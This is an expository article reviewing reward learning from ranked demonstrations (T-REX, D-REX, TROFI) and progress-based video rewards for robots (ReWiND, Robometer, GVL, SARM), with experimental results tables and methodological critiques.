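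### Turning a few runs into thousands of examples

A network with tens of thousands of parameters could memorise 66 comparisons, so T-REX trains on short clips instead of whole runs. It picks two runs, cuts a random clip from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked run as better. A 1,000-step run contains 951 clips of 50 steps, so one pair of runs can supply about 900,000 pairs of clips.

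Some of these labels are wrong. A good run may contain a stumble and a poor run a few smooth strides, and comparing those two clips will train the network to give the stumble a higher reward. Brown and colleagues accept these errors in exchange for the extra examples. If good moments are more common in the better runs, the errors should partly average out over thousands of pairs.

Using clips of equal length also stops the network from lowering its loss by adding the same bonus to every state's reward, because the bonus changes both sums equally and leaves P unchanged. When whole runs differ in length, such a bonus favours the longer one.

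For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues required the clip from the better run to start at least as late as the clip from the worse run. In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks, a random pair might show a poor run with half the wall gone and a good run that has only just started. The label would then favour the screen with more bricks left. The rule excludes such pairs and encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses, which Brown and colleagues suggest are the likely reasons it improved performance. The rule relies on later stages of a game being better, so it is less suitable for a task like running, where each stride should be as good as the last.

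The table compares these settings with those Brown and colleagues later used for D-REX. The robots were simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo.

| | T-REX, robots | T-REX, Atari | D-REX, robots | D-REX, Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked runs | 9 to 40 | 12 | 100, generated with noise | 100, generated with noise |
| Pairs of clips | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 per network | 40,000 |
| Clip length | 50 steps | 50 to 100 observations | up to 50 steps | 50 to 200 frames |
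| Networks | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | until validation error stopped falling |

The D-REX experiments on Atari used a fifth of the pairs for validation and measured the error on them after every 1,000 updates. Training stopped after six checks in a row without improvement. This guards against memorising the training pairs, but it cannot reveal a fault in the ranking, because the validation pairs come from the same ranking.

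#### The exception for Enduro

In Enduro, a racing game, a policy trained on a reward learned from short clips scored no points. Brown and colleagues used whole runs instead. They cut up to five frames from the start of each run and kept only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame, choosing the interval at random. They trained the network on the resulting 2,000 pairs for 10,000 steps.

The paper does not explain why the clips failed, but a few seconds of driving may look much the same in a good race and a bad one. D-REX did learn to play Enduro from clips of 50 to 200 frames, so short clips can work in that game. It had more runs to draw on, including completely random ones, so its examples of good and bad driving probably differed more.

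#### How many runs to rank

In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) tested how many runs someone has to rank. They trained a T-REX reward on clips from the ranked runs, used it to score every state in a fixed collection of recordings, and trained a policy on the scored recordings alone. The reward can be learned without recorded actions, but training the policy requires them.

Sestini and colleagues compared ranking all the runs with ranking a random 5% of them, on 12 collections from three simulated robots. The 5% version scored higher on six collections and lower on the other six. In one Hopper collection, 5% was ten runs. They cannot explain why fewer rankings sometimes worked better. The largest drop, from 52.7 to 40.2, was on a collection where results varied a lot between training runs.

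Some of these scores are weak evidence about the learned reward, because the policy was also trained to stay close to the recorded actions. On recordings of an expert Hopper, a constant reward gave a score of 95, compared with 109 for the reward learned from all the rankings. The learned reward clearly mattered on a mixed collection for another robot, Walker2D, where the constant reward gave 17 and the learned reward gave 109. The rankings came from the true return, and human rankings of so few runs might do worse.

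### Hiding the score

Brown and colleagues covered the on-screen score and number of lives in every Atari game they used. Otherwise, a network could fit the ranking from the score alone, and might learn only that a four-digit number is better than a three-digit one. Such a reward would contain no information about how to play, and the experiment would no longer show that an agent can learn without the true reward.

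They also covered other displays that could give away a player's progress:

- Beam Rider: the sector number and the number of enemy ships left
- Enduro: the lower half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race
- Seaquest: the number of divers rescued and the oxygen meter
- Hero: the power level and the inventory

Choosing these masks requires knowledge of the game, and a mask can hide useful information. In Seaquest, the submarine is lost if it runs out of oxygen, but a reward network cannot directly penalise a low supply if the oxygen meter is masked from its input.

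The same precaution applies outside games. If a kitchen camera prints a timestamp on each frame and the demonstrations are ranked by date, the network could fit the ranking using the timestamps.

### Averaging and rescaling the reward

To prevent overfitting on the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained five networks separately, each on different random pairs, and used the average of their outputs as the reward. Each network may learn accidental patterns in its own sample, and averaging reduces the influence of patterns the others do not share. Averaging does not help with a pattern that runs through all the demonstrations, since all five networks will learn it.

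The loss does not fix the scale of the reward, so one network's outputs may be ten times as large as another's and dominate the average. Brown and colleagues prevented this by dividing each network's outputs by their standard deviation. This scaling also matters for the robots, where they added a torque penalty to the learned reward by hand. Without a known scale, the penalty might be negligible or might outweigh the learned reward.

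For its Atari experiments, "Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations" passes the network's output through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), before giving it to PPO. This keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 1, which avoids problems with very large or very small rewards. It also changes what the policy maximises. The sigmoid preserves the order of individual states but not always the order of whole runs, and the network was trained on rankings of whole runs. For example, a run with two states worth 10 and 0 has a higher sum than a run with two states worth 2 each, 10 against 4. After the sigmoid, the sums are about 1.5 and 1.76, so the second run scores higher.

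A sigmoid is also always positive, so every extra step adds reward. Brown and colleagues worried that this bonus for staying alive might account for D-REX's success on Atari, so they trained PPO with a reward of 1 for every step. In Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive for a long time by doing nothing, this policy scored 0 and 1, compared with 248 and 801 for D-REX. In Beam Rider, it scored 5,584, compared with 7,220 for D-REX. The learned reward therefore contained more than a survival bonus, but in some games that bonus alone is enough to achieve much of D-REX's score.

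### Comparisons made during training

T-REX's loss comes from Christiano and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to train programs without demonstrations. In their method, a policy practises using the current reward while people compare pairs of clips of its behaviour and the reward network trains on all the answers so far. The formula has hardly changed since. *PrefO2O* (2026) describes the same preference model, with a reward that depends on actions as well as states.

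T-REX differs from the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues mainly in where its comparisons come from. The 2017 method collected 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game while the policy was learning, and a person judged each pair of clips directly. T-REX uses at most 66 comparisons for an Atari game, all fixed in advance, and labels each pair of clips by the ranking of the whole runs they came from.

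The saving in human time is smaller than these numbers suggest. Christiano and colleagues' clips lasted one to two seconds, people took three to five seconds to judge each pair, and each task required between half an hour and five hours of human time. Judging whole games takes longer. If each lasted two minutes, watching 66 pairs side by side would take 2.2 hours, and collecting six votes per pair would take 13 hours. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. T-REX's clearer advantage is that nobody has to answer questions while the policy trains.

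To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. If the predicted returns differ by 10 and the human prefers the clip with the lower one, the pair adds about 10 to the plain loss but only about 3 to the adjusted loss, so a single mistake has less influence. T-REX's loss has no such adjustment, even though cutting runs into clips adds wrong labels to any already in the ranking.

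Training on comparisons can also work better than training on scores. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the network to predict each clip's true total reward instead of which of two clips was better. Predicting totals worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

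When the comparisons are fixed in advance, nobody corrects the reward if the policy starts doing something new. Christiano and colleagues tested a version that collected answers only at the beginning of training, and it performed poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the same rally went on endlessly. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

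T-REX's success in several games shows that this is not always necessary. Its demonstrations may have made the difference because they covered a range of skill, whereas answers collected at the beginning mostly concern a policy that can barely play. In Pong, however, T-REX also learned a reward that favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

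## Using progress through a video as the reward

In a video of a successful attempt, later frames are usually nearer the goal than earlier ones. For example, a robot putting a cup on a plate reaches for the cup before holding it. A network can learn from the order of the frames to estimate how much of a task is complete, and a robot can use this estimate as its reward. This method needs no video rankings or recorded actions, but someone has to know that each video shows a success.

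### The training target

For a successful video of T frames, the usual target for frame t is t/T. Frame 30 of a 120-frame video has a target of 0.25, and the last frame has a target of 1. The network R takes the frames so far, o₁ to o_t, and a written instruction z. Training minimises

Σ (R(o₁, …, o_t; z) − t/T)², over all frames t.

Other methods apply the pairwise ranking loss to two frames instead of two runs, so that the later frame gets the higher score. This teaches the network the order of the frames but not how far apart they are.

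Both targets resemble ranking a learner's attempts by date, but they use time within a single attempt. T-REX learns what makes one run better than another, whereas a network trained on t/T learns how the end of a run differs from its start. It treats all successful runs alike, so a neatly folded towel and a badly folded one both end at 1. But one network can cover many tasks, because the instruction specifies which task to score. *Yuheng* (2026), which presents a recent progress model, points out that T-REX and similar methods typically train a separate reward for each task.

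### Early versions

Researchers first built such rewards from distances between images. Time-Contrastive Networks (2017) turned each video frame into a list of numbers. Frames filmed at the same moment from different angles got similar lists, while frames from different moments got different ones. A robot earned reward for keeping its list close to the demonstration's at each moment. XIRL (2022) learned to align videos of different bodies doing the same task and rewarded the learner for approaching the goal. VIP (2023) learned distances that reflect how easily the goal can be reached from the current image, and Rank2Reward (2024) learned its reward by learning to order video frames.

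Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that distance to the goal is a poor guide to progress when a task has several stages. Spreading a crumpled T-shirt flat on a table is the first stage of folding it, but may make it look less like a folded shirt.

### ReWiND

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot to learn a new task from a written instruction, without a demonstration of that task. They trained a small reward network on about five demonstrations each of 15 to 20 other tasks in the robot's own workspace, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. Besides using the t/T target, they paired videos with the wrong instruction and set every target for those pairs to 0, to make the network's output depend on the instruction.

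The demonstrations contain no failures, but a robot that is still learning fails often, and a network trained only on successes may give those failures high scores. ReWiND makes artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. For example, an altered 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup might run forwards to frame 60, when the robot has grasped the cup, and then backwards to frame 40, which looks roughly like losing it. The target scores rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40.

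To measure the effect, the researchers collected failures, near-successes and successes from policies in training on 17 unseen simulated tasks, then checked whether the reward ranked them in that order. The rank correlation was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it.

A network can also fit the targets by counting frames and ignoring what they show. ReWiND therefore marks the position of only the first frame. Marking every frame made the scores follow time more closely in unseen demonstrations (a correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79), but it worsened the ranking of the policies' runs (0.71 instead of 0.82).

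The robot first trains a policy on the demonstrations, using the learned reward. It then practises the new task, receiving the progress score at each step and a bonus for success. On eight unseen simulated tasks, the success rate after 100,000 steps was 79%, averaged over the middle half of the results. With the success bonus alone, the rate stayed near zero.

On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of practice raised the average success rate over five tasks, three of them new, from 12% to 68%. Practice with rewards from Video-Language Critic, an earlier model trained to score later frames higher, raised the rate only from 8% to 10%. A person reset the scene between attempts and signalled each success, so the robot did not learn from the video reward alone. Practice did not help when the starting policy confidently did the wrong task.

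### Robometer

*Robometer* presents a single reward model for many robots. Its training data contains over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, simulated runs and many failures. Failures are hard to use with a t/T target, because nobody knows how much progress each frame of a failed attempt represents. The model learns from failures by comparing whole runs, as T-REX does.

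It starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and trains it on the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success.

- Progress: for each frame of a successful video, the model spreads probability over ten levels between 0 and 1, and training moves this distribution towards t/T. Videos with the wrong instruction have a target of 0, and rewound videos have falling targets.
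- Preference: the model takes two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. The pairs set successes against failures, the right task against a different one, and normal videos against rewound ones.
- Success: the model predicts whether the task is complete in each frame.

The model takes eight frames from each video, whatever its length, so it cannot use length as a sign of quality.

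Adding the preference loss made the final scores much better at ranking failed, partly successful and fully successful runs of the same task. The researchers measured this with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On new recordings, the coefficient was 0.31 with the progress and success losses alone, 0.54 with preferences added, and 0.64 with real failures also added. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. The correlation between score and time in successful videos hardly changed across the three setups, at 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94, so a model can track successful videos closely and still be poor at recognising failure.

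In the robot tests, the reward model guided practice for π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that already succeeded in 20% of attempts. The learning method left π₀ unchanged and learned which random input to give it. After at most 45 minutes of practice on a single-stage task, success reached 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's, another vision-language model trained to score robot videos. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts.

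Robometer also decided when an attempt had succeeded, which a person had done for ReWiND. People only had to reset the scene.

### Prompting a general model

Generative Value Learning (GVL) estimates progress without training a model. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave 30 frames of a video and a description of the task to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the video showed. Shuffling the frames largely prevented this. The researchers told the model only which frame came first, because many videos look just as plausible backwards. In the prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces in part, they also asked for a negative percentage if a frame showed less progress than the starting scene.

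Ma and colleagues graded the answers by value-order correlation, the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. On one large robot collection, GVL averaged 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the model rated each frame separately. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, the median was 0.12, and it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one worked example.

They then used the estimates to train policies from demonstrations, giving more weight to actions followed by a rise in progress. On seven real tasks, the weighted version did better than plain cloning on four, equally well on one and worse on two. It did worse at opening a drawer and removing gears, where the overhead camera did not show progress clearly. Each task had only ten attempts, so most of these differences are weak evidence.

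Specially trained models have since outperformed GVL by a wide margin. The table shows results on 976 recordings that Robometer's developers collected at three universities. The first column of figures gives the correlation between score and time in successful videos, and the second gives Kendall's coefficient for ranking runs of different quality.

| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of runs |
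|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, so the comparison does not show what prompting the strongest current models would achieve. ReWiND's low scores are consistent with its own experiments, in which leaving out the demonstrations recorded in the robot's workspace cut the ranking correlation from 0.82 to 0.18. ReWiND is a reasonable choice for a single workspace but not for unfamiliar ones.

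### Pauses, detours and repeated motions

The t/T target measures elapsed time, which differs from progress whenever the demonstrator pauses or takes a detour. If a robot waits from frame 30 to frame 50 of a 100-frame video, the targets rise from 0.3 to 0.5 while the picture stays the same. A network that takes one image at a time will predict about 0.4 throughout, which does little harm, but one that takes the whole history may learn that waiting counts as progress. The targets also rise during a detour, so training can teach the network to reward the detour.

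Long tasks make the mismatch worse. SARM's developers found that a fully flattened T-shirt could have a target anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on how long the flattening and the folding took. They asked people to mark where each stage began and ended, and calculated the average share of time ᾱ_k that stage k took across all the videos. A frame that is a fraction τ of the way through stage k then gets the target

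ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱ_{k−1} + ᾱ_k τ.

If flattening takes half the time on average, a flat shirt always has a progress target of 0.5. Within a stage, the target still depends on elapsed time. In tests on real attempts by trained policies, SARM's scores correlated with the quality of the attempt at 0.94, compared with 0.50 for ReWiND and −0.39 for GVL.

SARM then scores a larger set of demonstrations, and cloning gives more weight to the segments where progress rises. The resulting policy folded a flattened shirt in 83% of attempts and a crumpled one in 67%, compared with 8% and 0% for plain cloning. The robot did no further practice, so the improvement came from reweighting the demonstrations.

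#### Mistakes and recoveries

Rewound videos are an imperfect substitute for real mistakes. A dropped cup falls, tips over and may roll away, whereas a reversed video of a cup being picked up shows a hand lowering it back into place. ReWiND argues that physically impossible sequences in rewound videos do no harm because the robot will never produce them. But the reward model can still lack examples of the mistakes the robot does make.

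In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, 263 of which contain a mistake and a recovery. People marked the frames where something went wrong, such as a dropped object or an empty grasp. During a mistake, the progress target falls no faster than it had been rising, and afterwards it rises again towards the end of the stage.

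The work also exposes a flaw in value-order correlation, which assumes that progress always increases. A model that correctly lowers its score when the robot drops a bottle therefore gets a worse result than one whose score keeps rising. Wang and colleagues instead compare predictions with the corrected targets. Their model keeps a memory of earlier frames. When an image fits several stages, it uses the well-supported estimate closest to its previous one. On the bottle task, its average error was 0.033, compared with 0.035 for SARM trained on the same targets, though SARM ordered the frames slightly better. Wang and colleagues have not yet used these estimates to train a policy.

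#### The same picture at different stages

Memory matters because identical images can show different amounts of progress. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that moves several objects one after another. Its first and second grasps may look almost the same, so a model without memory may give them the same score.

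Progress works poorly as a reward for continuous activities. The cheetah's 200th stride looks like its 20th, so similar states appear in the data with targets from nearly 0 to nearly 1. If the network takes one state at a time as input, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, about 0.5, which makes the reward almost constant. A ranking of fast and slow runs still works for the cheetah, because it does not depend on when each stride happened. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with measuring progress in wiping or stirring.

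*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) records which step of a task the robot is on instead of estimating overall progress from images. A language model divides the task into steps and writes a reward for each one, and a vision-language model checks images to decide whether the current step is complete. In one simulated test, the researchers undid part of the robot's work during an attempt. The robot then completed the task 76% of the time if the system could move its record back to an earlier step, and 1.5% of the time if it could not.

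In these checks, wrongly accepting an incomplete step does more damage than wrongly rejecting a completed one. Policies succeeded in 94% of attempts with perfect checks, 66% when the checker wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, and 22% when it wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps. After a wrong rejection the robot can try again, but after a wrong acceptance it receives a bonus and moves on to a step it is not ready for.

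### Teaching a beginner

RoboStep also tested five existing progress models as rewards for PPO, starting from an untrained policy on 75 simulated tasks. The average success rate was 4.4% with Robometer and 8.1% with RoboReward. A reward given only for completing the task did slightly better than either, at 8.8%. The best of the five models, SOLE-R1, reached 11.8%.

RoboStep reached 49%, but its rewards within each step use exact positions and distances from the simulator, which the video models did not have. The comparison with the completion-only reward is fairer, and the progress models did poorly in it.

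The results probably differ from Robometer's own tests because the starting policies differed. π₀ already succeeded one time in five, and its attempts looked much like the robot videos in Robometer's training data. Few of those videos show the aimless arm movements of an untrained policy. The simulated scenes may also have differed from the training data. The evidence so far suggests that these models are better at improving a robot that can sometimes do a task than at teaching a robot that can't yet do it.

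### Can the robot do better than the video?

A progress reward can favour a run faster than any in the data, but whether it does depends on how the progress score becomes a reward. Suppose progress rises steadily from 0 to 1, the demonstrator finishes in 100 steps and the robot finds a way to finish in 50. The table gives the returns for both runs.

| Reward at each step | Finish in 100 steps | Finish in 50 steps |
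|---|---|---|
| Progress score, run continues to step 200 | 150.5 | 175.5 |
| Progress score, run ends at success | 50.5 | 25.5 |
| Change in progress, no discount | 1 | 1 |
| Change in progress, γ = 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

If the run continues after success, a robot that finishes early earns more because it spends more time at the top score. If the run ends at success, a slower robot earns more, and one that hovers just short of the goal earns more still. ReWiND ends the run at success, so its success bonus has to be large enough that finishing earns more than hovering. With discounting, a large enough bonus also favours finishing early.

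There is little evidence that robots trained this way have outperformed their demonstrators. ReWiND and Robometer report improvements over the robot's starting policy. Their demonstrations include only successful attempts, so a robot that succeeds in 68% or 85% of attempts is less reliable than the recordings it learned from. The demonstrators' own success rates could be below 100%, though, if they discarded failed attempts. Neither paper's robot tests compare the robot's speed with the demonstrator's.

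Practice alone cannot explain the improvements, because similar practice with a worse reward achieved much less. Another experiment tested Robometer on two simulated tasks that a robot could eventually learn almost perfectly from a success signal alone. Robometer's progress rewards, learned from simulated robot data, made learning two to four times as efficient, but they would have made little difference to the robot's eventual reliability.

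Rewarding a better outcome is harder than rewarding a faster one. The demonstrator's finished towel already has a target of 1, so a neater fold cannot score higher. Robometer's preference loss does not solve this. For runs of the same task, it compares a success with a failure or a rewound video, or compares runs with different progress scores, so the model does not learn to prefer the better of two complete successes. Someone who wants neater towels would have to rank finished folds and train on that ranking, as in T-REX.

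## Training the policy and comparing it with the demonstrator

T-REX and D-REX fit a reward network to ranked runs, then use PPO to train a policy on the learned reward. At every step, the simulator returns a new state and the true reward. The training program discards the true reward and instead gives PPO the reward network's output for that state. The network stays fixed while the policy trains. Brown and colleagues used default PPO settings and 50 million frames per Atari game, or about 230 hours of play at the console's 60 frames per second. They scored the finished policy with the true reward over 20 or 30 episodes.

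With clips of equal length, shifting every state's reward by the same amount does not affect the ranking loss, but it can affect the policy that PPO learns. For example, if a run ends when the robot falls over and the average reward is 0.1 per step, staying upright for 1,000 steps earns 100 and falling after 50 steps earns 5. If every reward drops by 0.2, the same runs earn −100 and −5, and the robot does best to fall over immediately. On Atari, the sigmoid keeps every reward positive, which favours long games. A constant shift makes no difference to the cheetah, because its runs always last 1,000 steps.

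### Beating the average or beating the best

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues define two ways of outperforming a demonstrator. A policy beats the average if its expected true return is higher than the mean return of the demonstrations, and it beats the best if that expected return is higher than the return of every demonstration. A plain clone can sometimes beat the average, as in Pong, where their clone averaged 8.6, compared with 3.7 for the average demonstration and 14 for the best. They note that a clone may slightly outperform a demonstrator whose mistakes are random.

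Beating the best demonstration is harder, because the policy's average score is compared with what may be the demonstrator's luckiest run. But if all the demonstrations are terrible, any competent policy can beat the best one. The score that the same algorithm reaches when it trains on the true reward is therefore a useful third reference point.

### T-REX on Atari

For each of eight games, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 demonstrations by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games.

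| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

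T-REX more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four games, although its Q*bert score came from repeating one trick. It beat the best demonstration by 25% in Seaquest but scored nothing in Hero. In Pong, it lost by two points on average, while the best demonstration lost by six.

BCO did better than T-REX only in Hero, and GAIL never did. GAIL beat the average demonstration in only one game, Space Invaders. The comparisons were uneven, however. BCO learned its inverse dynamics model from 20,000 random steps, far less practice than T-REX had. GAIL was given the demonstrator's actions and ten demonstrations from the policy that had produced the best demonstration. But the researchers had tuned its settings on expert play.

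Neither method uses a ranking, except to choose which demonstrations to copy. Brown and colleagues gave BCO only the top-ranked demonstrations, but this did not help, probably because too little data remained. A ranking combined with long practice beat copying, but the results do not show how much the ranking and the practice each contributed.

The quality of the demonstrations also affects the comparison. The 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which collects comparisons during training, started from demonstrations that were on average 38 times as good as T-REX's. In Beam Rider it scored 4,100, more than T-REX but far less than its best demonstration, which scored 19,844. Both methods were tried on seven games. T-REX scored higher in three (Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest) and the older method in four, but T-REX beat its own best demonstration in six games, while the older method beat its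 own in only three.

### T-REX on simulated robots

The next table gives the distance each robot covered. The last column shows the result of training PPO on the true reward.

| Robot and number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
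| HalfCheetah, 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

The policy T-REX trained on the nine worst HalfCheetah demonstrations travelled almost four times as far as the best of them, but less than a quarter as far as PPO with the true reward. The demonstrations showed a crawl, and the policy crawled similarly but faster. With 24 demonstrations, the policy travelled a distance of 143 and developed a gait that Brown and colleagues call near-optimal. On Hopper, T-REX came very close to the true-reward result in two of three cases.

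T-REX did badly on Ant with both 12 and 40 demonstrations. With 12, it beat the best demonstration but still barely moved. With 40, some of them much better, it covered a distance of 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration. Even BCO went more than three times as far as T-REX. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward matched the true return less closely for Ant than for the other robots.

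GAIL beat the best Hopper demonstration in all three cases, although it trains a policy only to match the demonstrator. This is possibly because GAIL often gives a positive reward at every step, which encourages Hopper to stay upright regardless of what GAIL learns about the demonstrations.

### Novice human players

Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on recordings of novice players from the Atari Grand Challenge data set. They removed runs with duplicate scores, chose 12 of the rest for each game, and again ranked them by true score.

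| Game | Average novice run | Best novice run | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275 | 2,600 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 818 | 1,360 | 551 |
| Q*bert | 440 | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 290 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864 | 4,210 | 20,000 |

T-REX beat the best novice in three of the five games, so it does not depend on demonstrations from a computer program. It failed in two games where the player must navigate a maze while pursuing several goals.

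In Space Invaders, T-REX scored about the same with demonstrations from novices (1,092) as with those from PPO agents (1,033), although the best novice run scored 130 points less than the best PPO run. T-REX beat the best demonstration by 132% with the novice set and 72% with the PPO set, mainly because the novice demonstrations were worse.

### D-REX

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks without any human ranking. The table also includes a policy that Brown and colleagues trained with a reward of 1 for every time step and tested only on Atari.

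| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL | 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
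| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

Brown and colleagues report that D-REX beat the best demonstration by an average of 39% across six Atari games. The gains were 226% in Beam Rider, 85% in Enduro, 61% in Breakout, 21% in Space Invaders and 11% in Seaquest, while the result in Pong was −168%. The average excludes Q*bert, where D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Including it would raise the average to nearly 400%.

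The percentage for Pong has little meaning, because Pong scores can be negative. If we count from the lowest possible score, −21, the best demonstration's 14 becomes 35 and D-REX's −9.5 becomes 11.5, a drop of 67%. This change alone would make the average gain 56%. The results for individual games are more informative than either average.

D-REX's scores also varied a lot between runs of the same policy. In Space Invaders, the standard deviation was 501 over 20 games, so the average has a standard error of about 112 points. D-REX's lead of 193 points over the best demonstration is less than two standard errors. On Hopper, the standard deviation was 1,574 for an average of 2,072, and GAIL did better.

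Brown and colleagues report each policy's worst game as well as its average. D-REX's lead was reliable in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest, where even its worst game beat the best demonstration, but in Pong its worst game was a 21-point loss.

### How much a survival bonus explains

Policies trained on the reward of 1 per step outscored the best demonstration given to D-REX in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so half of D-REX's six Atari wins were possible without demonstrations. D-REX scored about 30% to 40% higher than these policies in the three games, so its learned reward did help.

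The best evidence for the learned reward comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where the bonus alone scored 0 and 1, respectively. In Space Invaders, the bonus beat the average demonstration but not the best one.

Brown and colleagues did not run this test for T-REX, but a rough comparison is possible because they trained both methods' Atari policies with default PPO settings for the same number of frames. T-REX scored higher than the survival bonus in Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Beam Rider, T-REX scored 3,336, which was about two and a half times the best demonstration but well below the bonus's 5,584.

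The same question is open for Hopper, whose run normally ends when it falls. Training it with a constant reward of 1 per step would show how much of its improvement comes from staying upright.

### How the experiments favoured the learner

For both methods on Atari, and for D-REX on the robots, Brown and colleagues trained three policies and reported the one with the highest true score. If each policy has an even chance of beating the best demonstration, the best of three will beat it seven times in eight. Selecting a policy this way requires knowing the true reward. The baselines had the same advantage, so the selection matters more when comparing a policy with the demonstrator than when comparing methods. The T-REX robot results avoid this problem by averaging five PPO runs.

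Except in the test with novices, the demonstrations came from partly trained PPO agents. For D-REX, the researchers chose agents that played much better than chance but much worse than PPO eventually could. This guaranteed that better behaviour was possible and that the learner's own algorithm, PPO, could find it. A human expert may leave much less room for improvement, or use skills that PPO would not discover.

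Most of the T-REX rankings came from the true score. With crowd workers' rankings instead, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five Atari games rather than seven. On most robot tasks, ranking demonstrations by date worked about as well as ranking them by true score.

The torque penalty added to T-REX's reward on the robots is part of the true reward. It could not directly raise the results, which measure only distance. It may have helped indirectly by discouraging jerky movements, but Brown and colleagues do not report results without it.

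### Training from recordings alone

PPO needs a great deal of practice, which is expensive or unsafe on many real machines. TROFI, by Sestini and colleagues, uses a T-REX reward but trains the policy on a fixed set of recordings. The policy maximises the average of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action in state s, and π(s) is the policy's action. Q estimates the total discounted reward that will follow an action, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Without it, the policy might choose an untried action because Q overestimates it, and would have no chance to discover the mistake.

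The next table adds up the scores on TROFI's 12 collections of robot recordings. A random policy scores about 0 on each collection and an expert about 100.

| Training method | Total over 12 collections |
|---|---|
| TROFI, best share of runs ranked for each collection | 1,017 |
| True reward | 992 |
| TROFI, same share ranked throughout | 960 to 987 |
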